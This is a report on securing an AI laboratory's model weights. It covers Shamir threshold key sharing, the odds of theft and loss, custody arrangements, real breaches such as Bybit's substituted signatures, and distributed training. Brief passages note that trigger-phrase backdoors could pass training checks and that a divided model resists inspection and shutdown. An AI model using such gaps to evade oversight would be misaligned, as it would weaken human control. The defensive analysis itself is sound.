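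| 12:00 | An engineer offers to delete some embarrassing test results and send the weights to a friend in Toronto | Nobody immediately tells him to stop |

The staff should carry out the 11:00 task using the outside custodian's backup, because discussing the task won't show whether the backup works. Half a day for twelve people costs about $5,500 in salaries, and four hours of a lawyer's time might add $2,800.

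The staff can fix a missing phone number in a minute, but if the model won't run from the backup, the board should postpone other security spending until it does. The staff should repeat whatever they failed within a month, this time also without the second cloud administrator.

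## Dividing keys and approvals among several holders

The outside custodian in that rehearsal keeps an encrypted copy of the weights and, in another place, the codes that open it. A dishonest custodian could use both to steal the model, and a careless one could lose the codes, making the copy impossible to open. Threshold custody reduces both risks by dividing the power to open the copy among several holders. In a k-of-n arrangement, opening it requires at least k of the n holders, in any combination.

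Suppose the laboratory chooses 3-of-5. Two administrators use a computer with no network connection to generate a random 32-byte key and encrypt the 140 GB file with it. A program turns the key into five shares, and the administrators give one to each holder and erase the key. They can store the encrypted file in several places, because nobody can read it without the key. When the laboratory needs its backup, any three holders bring their shares to a clean computer, which rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and erases the key.

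Simply cutting the key into five pieces would be much worse. All five holders would be needed to recover the key, and anyone who collected four pieces would have only about 51 bits left to guess, which rented GPUs could probably do in days.

### Shamir's method by hand

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, replaced the locks with a method based on school geometry, where two points determine a straight line but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

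Take a 2-of-3 arrangement in which the secret is 42. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means dividing each result by 97 and keeping the remainder. The person dividing the secret picks a random slope from 0 to 96, say 15, and uses the line

f(x) = 42 + 15x (mod 97)

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The three shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87.

If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate that the line rises by 87 − 57 = 30 over two steps, or 15 per step. They then go back one step from 57 to get the secret, 57 − 15 = 42.

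From their own share, the first holder knows only that the line passes through 57 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 57. If it were 90, the slope would be 64, because 90 + 64 = 154 and 154 − 97 = 57. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share gives no reason to prefer any secret over another. Without the modulus, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could have ruled out any secret of 57 or more.

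A real key needs a far larger prime number than 97. A 3-of-5 arrangement also needs a curve, f(x) = secret + ax + bx², with a and b chosen at random, because it takes three points to determine the curve. Two shares are consistent with every possible key, so a faster computer doesn't help a thief who has only two. Each share is about as long as the key and fits on one line of paper. If the laboratory divided the weights themselves this way, every holder would have to store another 140 GB.

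A small mistake can spoil the result, though. If the third holder misreads 87 as 88, the same calculation gives 90 instead of 42 and does not show who made the mistake. The laboratory can record a hash of each real share, so that holders can check their own before anybody combines them.

### Shared keys and multiple signatures

Many organisations instead give each holder their own complete key and have software accept an action only after k holders have signed it. This extends the two-person rule to larger groups. Nobody assembles a master key, and the signatures record who approved what.

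Signatures can authorise a program to decrypt a file, but they cannot decrypt it themselves, so anyone who controls the program can ignore them. If the key itself is divided, the file stays locked until enough holders combine their shares, and no program is needed to enforce this. However, the computer that combines the shares briefly has the whole key.

Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques electronically. Any three executives insert their cards into a device, which builds a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. He pointed out that the device needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets. But someone could alter it to keep the key, so it must be protected against tampering. Some newer systems avoid this danger by having each holder do part of the calculation separately, so the complete key never exists in one place.

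The laboratory can use a divided key for its offline backup, which it will rarely open, and require several signatures for actions on its live systems, such as closing the backup account or making a new copy of the weights.

### How likely theft and loss are

Suppose each share has a chance p of falling into the wrong hands during a year, and a chance q of being unavailable when the laboratory needs it. Suppose also that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. A thief needs at least k shares, and the laboratory loses access if more than n − k are unavailable:

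P(theft) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

P(loss) = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. For a 3-of-5 arrangement with p = 5%, the chance of theft is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. With q = 10%, the chance of loss is about 0.86%.

These inputs are illustrative because the laboratory cannot measure them for its own holders, but they are useful for comparing arrangements. The last column below adds a 2% chance that a single event exposes every share.

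| Arrangement | Theft | Loss | Theft, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 27% | 2.0% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 2.0% |

Shamir recommended splitting a key into n = 2k − 1 shares, any k of which can recover it, as in 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 4-of-7 schemes. The owners can then recover the key after losing k − 1 shares, and a thief who obtains k − 1 shares learns nothing about it.

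### The cryptologists' lost election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, held an election for seven posts, including president and treasurer (IACR, 2025). Members voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. The IACR chose an arrangement like the one in the table's second row: three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result.

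One of them, Moti Yung, lost his key. In an announcement reposted to a cryptography mailing list (Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*), the IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could recover the result. The IACR had to hold the election again. According to heise online's *WTF*, Yung resigned as a trustee, and the IACR adopted a written procedure for handling keys.

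*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the new election used a 2-of-3 threshold. Commenters on the post objected that any two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One proposed a 3-of-5 threshold, which would still require three trustees to collude and would still work if two keys were lost. That seems the better choice if the association can find five trustees.

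The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if the laboratory lost the key to its only surviving copy of the weights, it would have to repeat a training run that cost about $1 million.

### When one event exposes every share

The shared cause affects the chance of theft far more than the choice of threshold does. For 3-of-5, it raises the chance from 0.12% to 2.1%, or about 18 times. Moving to 4-of-7 would lower this only to 2.0%, and the laboratory would have to find two more holders. It should spend the effort on removing shared causes instead.

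Humanity Protocol, a company that verifies people's identity by scanning their palms, lost $36 million in June 2026 even though it had divided approval among four people. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports that somebody had accidentally saved backups of seven private keys on one developer's computer during the launch of the company's network. Crypto News Australia's *Humanity Protocol Hack Drains $36M After Compromised Laptop Exposes Bridge Controls* adds that independent investigators ruled out theft by an insider.

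The people who create the shares can most easily ruin the scheme. The laboratory should create the shares on an offline computer with no backup software, print each share once, and then destroy the computer's disk. Two people should watch the whole process.

If all five holders keep their shares on the same product, one flaw in it could also expose every share. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* that hackers had drained that sum from Coldcard devices, which store cryptocurrency keys. The laboratory can spread the shares across two or three products, or keep them on paper in sealed envelopes.

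### Choosing holders and places

The same reasoning applies to a government that has m of the n holders within its reach. It can compel them to recover the key if m is at least k. It can prevent everyone else from recovering the key if fewer than k holders are outside its reach (n − m < k). With five holders, the numbers are as follows.

| Threshold | Holders a government must reach to recover the key | Holders it must reach to block the others |
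|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |

A high threshold makes it harder to force recovery of the key but easier to block it. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, the laboratory could put two holders in one country, two in a second and one in a third, so that no single government could force or block recovery. Any two of the three governments could do both if they cooperated, and allied governments often help one another's investigators. To read the encrypted file, a government would need a copy of it as well as the key.

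When the laboratory counts how many shares each country could reach, it should consider more than the holders' home addresses. A share in a bank's deposit box is within reach of the country where the bank is. A holder who flies to a conference is within reach of the host government, and American courts can sometimes summon US citizens who live abroad. The laboratory should also count how many shares could be reached through a single employer, building or family. If three holders work for the same law firm, one burglary there may yield enough shares to use the key.

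Foreign holders are also harder to meet and vet, and the laboratory may need an export licence before it gives anyone abroad a means of opening the weights. Its present plan mainly defends against criminals and insiders, so five holders in its own country would probably be enough. The laboratory would have to accept that its own government could compel all five.

| Holder | Where the share is kept | What could go wrong |
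|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | A safe at home | She quarrels with the board |
| The second cloud administrator | A bank deposit box | He resigns |
| A non-executive director in another city | A different bank | She forgets the box exists |
| The outside lawyer | The firm's safe | The firm merges or drops the laboratory as a client |
| A retired engineer in a third city | A safe at home | He falls ill or dies |

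Only two of the holders are staff, so employees cannot recover the key without an outsider. The university department that stores the encrypted backup has no share. Shamir showed that a company can give its president several shares to reflect her rank, but the laboratory should avoid this because a chief executive with two shares would need only one accomplice.

Three of the five holders can also keep the laboratory out of its own backup by refusing to cooperate. They might want money or think the model is too dangerous to recover. A written agreement should specify who may request a share, how the holder confirms the request and which reasons for refusing are acceptable.

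### An order to assemble the key

A laboratory that divides its key is still bound by court orders. In the United States, a company generally has to produce whatever it controls, including things it has a right to demand from other people. If the holders have agreed to supply their shares on request, a judge can order the laboratory to request them. The judge may also be able to issue orders to the holders directly.

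The chief executive could truthfully say that she can't open the file alone, but a judge would ask what she had done to obtain two more shares. People can generally defend themselves against a contempt charge by proving that they can't comply, but they must show that they really tried. A judge would have little sympathy if the laboratory had divided the key to avoid complying with court orders.

A court might not need the key shares, because it could order the laboratory to hand over the copy its researchers use every day.

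### The internet's root key

The best-known arrangement of this kind protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Operators sign the system's records so that computers can detect forged answers. Trust in these signatures ultimately depends on one key at the top of the system, called the root. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) states that PTI manages the root as an affiliate of ICANN, which coordinates internet names.

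The root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that can sign with it. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) describes a spare device at each site, a duplicate site on the other side of the country, and two groups of outsiders. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets out the outsiders' jobs. Fourteen cryptographic officers have keys to deposit boxes containing the smart cards that operate the devices. Seven recovery holders keep cards that would decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe. Most of the outsiders therefore control access to the equipment and have no piece of the key.

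The officers meet about four times a year for a key ceremony. Also present are ICANN staff, outside auditors and employees of Verisign, the company that signs the root's day-to-day records with a second key (CircleID, 2023). A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that will need signatures during the next quarter, and these are all signed at the ceremony. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers then attest to the internet community that everyone followed the procedure. IANA, the part of ICANN responsible for the root, publishes the scripts, logs and photographs (IANA, *DNSSEC Information*).

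A twelve-person laboratory can write a script, appoint a witness instead of inviting an audience, and save up tasks so that it uses the key only once or twice a year.

Even this well-funded system has fallen behind schedule. ICANN first replaced the root key in 2018 and planned to replace it every three years after that. The pandemic forced people to attend the ceremonies remotely. Staff generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because its hardware had reached the end of its life, according to a presentation from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. They generated another in 2024, which ICANN scheduled for first use on 11 October 2026, eight years after the previous change.

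### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although every transfer from it required three people's signatures. The FBI (2025) estimated the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack. The thieves got into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose website Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. They added code to the site that acted only when one of Bybit's signers was using the site. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code substituted a different instruction, collected the signature and restored the original details. The substituted instruction would put the wallet under the control of a program the thieves had written. Once they had three signatures,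 they could submit the instruction and take everything in the wallet.

The signatures were genuine, so the threshold worked as designed. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet's contracts or source code. The signers' separate hardware devices might have revealed the substitution, but a person would have found the data hard to interpret. CertiK reports that one signer admitted he hadn't checked his device before signing. It also describes a similar trick that cost another company, Radiant Capital, about $50 million four months earlier.

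Adding more signers would have helped very little if they had all trusted the same web page. Rivas and colleagues suggest two better defences: a simpler wallet that permitted only ordinary transfers, which Bybit's signers could have read and understood, and a separate service to check each transaction against fixed rules.

A request to release the weights should state in plain words which file it concerns, which machine will receive it and why. Each holder reads the request on their own device and phones a colleague to compare the file's hash. A separate program refuses any destination not on an approved list. Holders should also distrust the computer that combines the key shares, because altered software could appear to recover the key normally while sending it to a thief. Two people should build that software separately and compare the results.

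Approvals should also expire. On 1 April 2026 the trading platform Drift lost about $280 million after an attacker seized the administrative powers of its security council. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved a feature that keeps transactions from expiring. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that observers suspected the attacker had tricked people into helping. If the laboratory's approvals expire after 24 hours, nobody can use them weeks later, when the signers may have forgotten them.

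### Replacing holders and practising recovery

Shamir's method lets the laboratory add a holder without changing the existing shares. In the worked example, a fourth holder would receive f(4) = 102, which becomes 5 after subtracting 97. Adding a holder is a poor way to replace somebody who leaves, because that person may have kept a copy of their share. The laboratory's 3-of-5 arrangement would effectively become 3-of-6, and the chance of theft would nearly double, from 0.12% to 0.22%.

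Giving everyone a new share of the same secret is safer. If the new slope in the worked example is 20, the shares become 62, 82 and 5. A thief who combined the first holder's old share, 57, with the second holder's new one, 82, would get the wrong secret, 32. The remaining holders have to destroy their old shares, because enough of those would still open the file.

Issuing new shares every year also stops a thief from collecting them slowly. If each share has a 5% chance of leaking in any year, there is about an 8% chance that at least three of the original five will have leaked after five years. With annual replacement, the chance that at least three shares from the same year leak is about 0.6% over the same period. New shares don't help if the key itself has leaked. The laboratory then has to encrypt the weights with a new key and delete the old encrypted copies, although it can't delete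 one that a thief has already taken.

A lost share is just as urgent. Once one of the five shares is permanently lost, the chance that the laboratory can't open its backup rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. After a second loss it is 27%, the same as in the 3-of-3 row. The laboratory should therefore have reserve holders ready, and two would be enough. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a dozen reserve holders for the root key, from places including Canada, Morocco and Taiwan.

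Every three months, an administrator can ask each holder to open the envelope or device and check the share against its hash. Once a year, three holders chosen at random should rebuild the key on an offline computer, decrypt the backup and confirm that the weights are intact. Without random selection, the same reliable people would come every time, leaving most of the ten possible groups of three untested. The laboratory can issue the new shares in the same session to avoid assembling the key twice.

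At least one rehearsal should assume that a holder can't travel. The staff should also record how long it takes to gather three shares. If it takes four days because two shares are in banks that close at weekends, the board can decide before an emergency whether that delay is acceptable.

### What a divided key leaves open

A divided key protects only what is inside the encrypted file. The laboratory can protect its written training recipe this way, but a researcher who remembers the recipe can repeat it without anyone's share of the key.

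The weights have a similar problem whenever somebody uses the model, because ordinary AI software can't calculate with encrypted weights. The server has to decrypt them and keep them readable in memory until it shuts down. Even with confidential computing, the processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them.

The laboratory could require three of the five holders to take part each time the server starts. This would protect the weights if a burglar stole the disks while the server was off. But a working laboratory will keep the server running nearly all the time, and while it is running, an intruder who controls it can copy the weights without any holder's approval.

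## Central custody compared with distribution among trusted parties

Dividing a key protects the laboratory's backup but not the copy on its running server, so the board still has to decide who will hold the model that people use. The laboratory could hold it alone. It could give complete copies to several organisations it trusts, or divide the key to an encrypted copy among them, as it does with the backup. It could also divide the model itself, so that each party stores and runs a few of the model's layers (the successive steps of its calculation) and nobody has them all.

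People tend to call any arrangement other than sole custody "decentralised", even though the risks differ greatly. Five complete copies of a model are very hard to lose, but a thief needs only one of them. Splitting the model into five separate parts makes it very hard to steal, but losing any one part can make the model unusable.

### The four arrangements side by side

Suppose, as before, that each holder has a 5% chance of being robbed in a given year and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the laboratory needs them, and that these risks are independent between holders. With a single custodian, the laboratory has a 5% chance of theft and a 10% chance of being unable to get the model when it needs it. When five parties hold complete copies, a thief needs only one, so the chance of theft rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. The laboratory cannot get the model only if all five holders are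 unavailable, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

If five parties each hold a different fifth of the model, a thief has to rob all five to get it, and the chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%. But the model doesn't work if any part is missing, so the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| | One custodian | Five complete copies | 3-of-5 threshold custody | A model in five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
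| Sabotage | One person may be able to alter or delete everything | An altered copy stands out against the others | A saboteur can delete the encrypted file but can't alter it unnoticed | Any holder can spoil the result, and nobody can inspect the whole |
| Theft | 5% | 22.6% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| Confiscation | One order can take the model or block its use | One order can take a copy; a government must reach all five to block its use | A government must reach three holders to take it, or three to block it | A government must reach all five to take it, but only one to block it |
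| Loss | 10% | 0.001% | 0.86% | 41% |
| Misuse by a holder | The custodian can release it | Any of the five can release it | Three have to agree | All five have to agree |
| Speed of research | Fastest | Fast, apart from keeping the copies up to date | Unaffected, but opening the file may take days | Slowest, because every calculation crosses the internet |

The 22.6% figure applies only if the other organisations protect the model as well as the laboratory does. For five complete copies to be as safe from theft as one, each holder would have to reduce its own risk to about 1%. A large technology company might manage that, but a university department probably wouldn't.

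The second copy gives the laboratory most of its protection against loss. Keeping two complete copies instead of one cuts the chance of loss from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of theft from 5% to 9.75%. If losing the model means repeating a $1 million training run, the second copy saves $90,000 on average. It is therefore worth having only if a theft would do less than about $1.9 million of damage. Encrypting the second copy and dividing its key avoids most of this trade-off.

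If two parties hold each of the model's five parts instead of one, the chance of losing the model falls from 41% to about 4.9%, and a thief's chance of collecting all five parts is still below 0.001%. However, the laboratory would need ten trustworthy parties, and it already struggles to find five.

Complete copies are the best protection against sabotage of a finished model, because staff can compare the copies' hashes to find one that somebody has changed. The copies don't help if somebody sabotaged the model before the laboratory sent them out.

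### One holder's mistake

An honest holder may also release the model because they believe this is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this becomes more likely as the number of holders grows. In its example, several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery, and each estimates the step's value with some random error. A harmful step will still be taken if one person overestimates its value badly enough, even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate.

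If each of N holders has a chance p of wrongly releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is

P(release) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five people hold the work and each has a 2% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. The 2% is invented, and people can be much worse at judging a borderline case. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of the step is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

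The clearest historical case Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In another case, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was more harmful. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether the staff were wrong.

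The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a release. If all five holders have to approve it and each has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing, a good release has a 9.6% chance of failing. A 3-of-5 rule reduces both dangers, because three or more holders have only about a 0.008% chance of independently making the same mistake. But the holders will read the same report and talk to one another, so one persuasive colleague could mislead three of them at once.

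Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and talk it over. If they can't, each should consider that being the only one who wants to act would be a sign of having overestimated the value of acting. In another of their examples, a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero, but two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on one above 1. A holder can also accept the group's decision while still disagreeing with it.

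*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole lesson, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. The objection is serious because a rule that restrains reckless people also restrains whistleblowers and people who are ahead of their time.

The laboratory can take account of both views by requiring more people for actions it could not undo. One person can already pause a training run, and one person should also be free to report a danger to a director, because a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. Nobody can recall released weights, so releasing them should require three people.

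### One project or several

The problem of the hasty holder also arises in a much older debate about whether developers should share the code of a nearly finished AGI. Opponents argue that each recipient can decide for themselves whether it is safe enough to launch, or change its goals first, so the hastiest will launch before the rest. Supporters reply that sharing stops any one group from getting far ahead, and that users of open-source software can develop their own version if its owner abuses them. Opponents answer that having your own copy doesn't protect you from what others do with theirs. Supporters think it gives a little protection, because people with good tools can build better defences.

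The case for distribution assumes that nobody can leap ahead by secretly improving the shared code, and that a group of rough equals can contain a member that behaves badly. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a model the size of the laboratory's, which is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage. They are much less safe for a system that could do irreparable harm within days of a careless launch, because each new recipient adds another chance of disaster.

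*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers whether a single project would be easier to defend than several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so it may face stronger attacks sooner. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, and a big enough project could have more of both than several small ones combined. Forethought tentatively concludes that the effect on theft is unclear and that centralising is probably bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power.

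Its comparison leaves out the possibility that a central project with everybody's computers might reach a dangerous ability years before separate projects would, when defences were still poor. A fair comparison would look at how well each option protects the same ability, even if they reach it at different times.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether to centralise, but lists ways to make a single government project less dangerous. Its board would have to approve training new models. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. People who measured the risks would work separately from those who managed them. A researcher could argue a safety concern anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to settle the dispute as well as record it.

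These rules are sensible, and a small laboratory can copy several of them using only some of its directors' time. But nobody has a good answer to Forethought's question of what would make a central project obey such rules once it had become very powerful.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, favour decentralisation for a more philosophical reason. They see civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people and machines and shaped, imperfectly, by their voluntary dealings. They would rather strengthen that process than replace it with one system built to pursue a fixed goal. But they say that none of their proposals can work without trustworthy computer security, which the world doesn't have. In their account, engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but industry has built trillions of dollars' worth of software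 on foundations that nobody can secure.

That admission weakens the case for distributing secrets today, because a flaw in an operating system that all five holders use could let a thief steal from all of them. The table leaves out this risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more concerned with who knows what the weights can do than with who has them. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that AI companies will hide their first AGI for months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether it is safe. He thinks such a group would probably persuade itself that a dangerous system was trustworthy. Even if the system were trustworthy, the group would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

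Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up the AI race. He now believes that rivals are racing as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign spies will learn most of the secrets, much as the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while the US Congress did not. He wants companies to keep the weights closed but publish what their internal models can do and why they consider them safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access.

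His point about spies is more convincing for a leading company than for a laboratory that no foreign agency has noticed. But his compromise doesn't depend on that point, because publishing a test result doesn't give a thief the model's weights. A laboratory of twelve has even fewer people to judge its model than the small group he worries about. Letting ten outside researchers use the model through the laboratory's reviewed interface would nearly double the number of people looking for faults.

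Supporters of decentralisation still need a way to deal with a holder who acts hastily. Goertzel, who works on an open AI network at the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, admits in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that this is a weak point in his case for such a network, since somebody could copy part of it and retrain it for selfish ends. He proposes protecting the part of the system that chooses the next step of reasoning, which he considers the hardest part to build. The network would divide this controller into secret shares on many machines. The machines would work out the next step without ever assembling the controller, using multiparty computation, a method of calculating a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

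Goertzel acknowledges several weaknesses in his scheme. A thief could watch the network's behaviour for long enough to train an imitation, or corrupt enough of the holders. A single debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form could defeat the scheme. A group of authorised holders could misuse the system together. The protection would be weakest early on, before the network had learned much worth protecting. He has only begun on the mathematics, and he expects to encrypt only a thin layer of the work because encrypting more would take too much computation. His design is for a system that reasons with explicit logic, so the laboratory couldn't apply it to an ordinary language model.

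### Training complete copies in distant places

Other groups have trained ordinary language models on computers scattered across the internet. In most of these projects every participant has the complete model, so distributing the work does not divide the secret among them.

The best example for the laboratory is the 72-billion-parameter model described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which is almost exactly the size of the laboratory's own. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the training. Each participant trained its own copy on different text for about 20 minutes, then sent the others a summary of how its weights had changed, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Everyone applied the average of these changes before starting the next round. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 did so over the whole run.

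Exchanging the summaries took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips were computing roughly 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues compare this with about 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed model with only 10 billion parameters. A 2025 test of their compression method on an 8-billion-parameter model had reached 95.7%, so making the model nine times as large added only 1.2 percentage points of waiting time. If the laboratory's 33-day run lost the same 5.5% to waiting, it would take about two days longer and cost an extra $59,000.

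The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% to Llama 2's 65.6% on a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3% on a test of everyday common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about how the model compares with today's best.

This method is, however, the worst of the four arrangements for secrecy. That didn't matter to Lidin and colleagues, because they published the weights anyway. But if 70 parties held a secret model and each had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 97%.

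Strangers could also try to sabotage the training, so the organisers' software tested some contributions in each round by measuring whether they improved the model's predictions of a small sample of text. It also limited how far any one participant could move the average. These safeguards should catch lazy or clumsy contributions, but they might well miss a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, because the model would otherwise predict text normally.

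### Training a model in parts

A project can instead give each participant a different section of the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way in 40 days (*Agora*, 2026). Outsiders could join and leave as they liked, and 330 outside machines took part, most using consumer graphics cards and connected over the internet.

The model had seven stages, and each machine held only one. Coordinating programs, which held no weights, sent a piece of text to a machine holding the first stage, received the intermediate numbers it calculated, passed them to a machine holding the second stage, and so on to the last. They then went back through the same machines so that each could work out how to adjust its own stage. The team compressed the intermediate numbers about a hundredfold so that home internet connections could carry them. Several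 machines held each stage, and they regularly averaged a small part of their weights to keep their copies similar.

The system did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional data centre, and the model learned almost as well. At that rate the laboratory's $1 million run would cost about $1.6 million, or take 52 days on the same number of chips. Five partners with data centres would probably do better than people with home computers.

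Avraham and colleagues also expect distribution to slow larger models less. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the calculation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. This reasoning seems sound, but a larger model may also need more stages, which adds delays, and the run didn't test it on a model of 70 billion parameters.

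Pluralis could apparently have assembled the whole model whenever it liked, because it ran the first and last stages itself, had its own machines in the middle ones and saved the checkpoints. The paper's summary says that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but this seems true only of the outsiders. The model could also leak through the coordinating programs, which have access to the inputs and outputs of every stage. Somebody who recorded enough of these might be able to train substitutes for the sections they lacked.

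### Parts that stop fitting together

A patient outsider could also leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Pluralis, proposes a way to make the collected stages useless.

Suppose two parties each hold one section of a model. The first section multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The holders agree on a random number, say 2. One doubles its 6 to 12, the other halves its 5 to 2.5, and both delete the random number. Together the sections still multiply by 30. But a thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would have a model that multiplies by 15.

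Real sections contain matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The holders choose a random invertible matrix T. They replace V, the last matrix in one section, with VT, and U, the first matrix in the next section, with T⁻¹U. The product is unchanged, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. In one of the models tested, T had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so a thief couldn't guess it. The holders repeat this about every 30 seconds. Newcomers must wait for two changes before joining, because anyone present both before and after a single change could work out how to reverse it.

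Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small models with almost no effect on their answers. During use, the changes added about 3% to response times and 10% to memory, and they added 1.6% to training time. When the researchers joined mismatched sections of a 1-billion-parameter model and tried to repair it with more training, they needed at least 60% of the computing that training from scratch would have taken.

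If the 60% also holds for the laboratory's model, which is 70 times as large, it would come to about $600,000. That is within the budget RAND assumes for crime syndicates and industrial spies, so the method would make theft poor value but not impossible. Long and colleagues simulated everything on single machines and didn't test attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of the hardware.

The changes give no protection if conspirators hold all the sections at once. Five fixed partners who never exchange sections need the changes much less than an open network of strangers does. They would still help against a burglar who robbed one partner in March and another in June, much as issuing new key shares does.

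If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for dangerous tendencies or easily shut the model down. Long and colleagues point out this drawback themselves, and it should worry an AI safety laboratory more than any other. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results, but this is a poor substitute for interpretability research.

Using a divided model can be slow too. Long and colleagues cite Petals, a 2023 system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model across volunteers' computers at up to six tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a test of 10,000 questions, asked one at a time and each answered in 1,000 tokens, would take the laboratory about 19 days. Running many questions at once would shorten this considerably. Cryptographic methods could in principle keep the weights hidden while the model runs, but Long and colleagues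 think they require far too much computation at this scale.

### What suits each asset

The laboratory can choose a different arrangement for each asset.

| Asset | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | One custodian, with the two-person rule and a limit on outgoing data | Researchers need it every day, and each extra copy is another target |
| Backup of the weights | Threshold custody, 3-of-5 | The laboratory rarely opens it, and losing it could cost $1 million |
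| Checkpoints during training | One custodian, in storage that nobody can overwrite | At 66 TB, they are awkward to copy elsewhere |
| Shared code and training data | Complete copies at two outside sites | Theft matters less than tampering, which comparing the copies will reveal |
| Unpublished techniques | A compartment of four people, with a written copy in the encrypted backup | People have to know them to use them |
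| Cloud accounts | Two administrators, with several signatures for anything irreversible | One person must be able to act quickly, but not to destroy everything |
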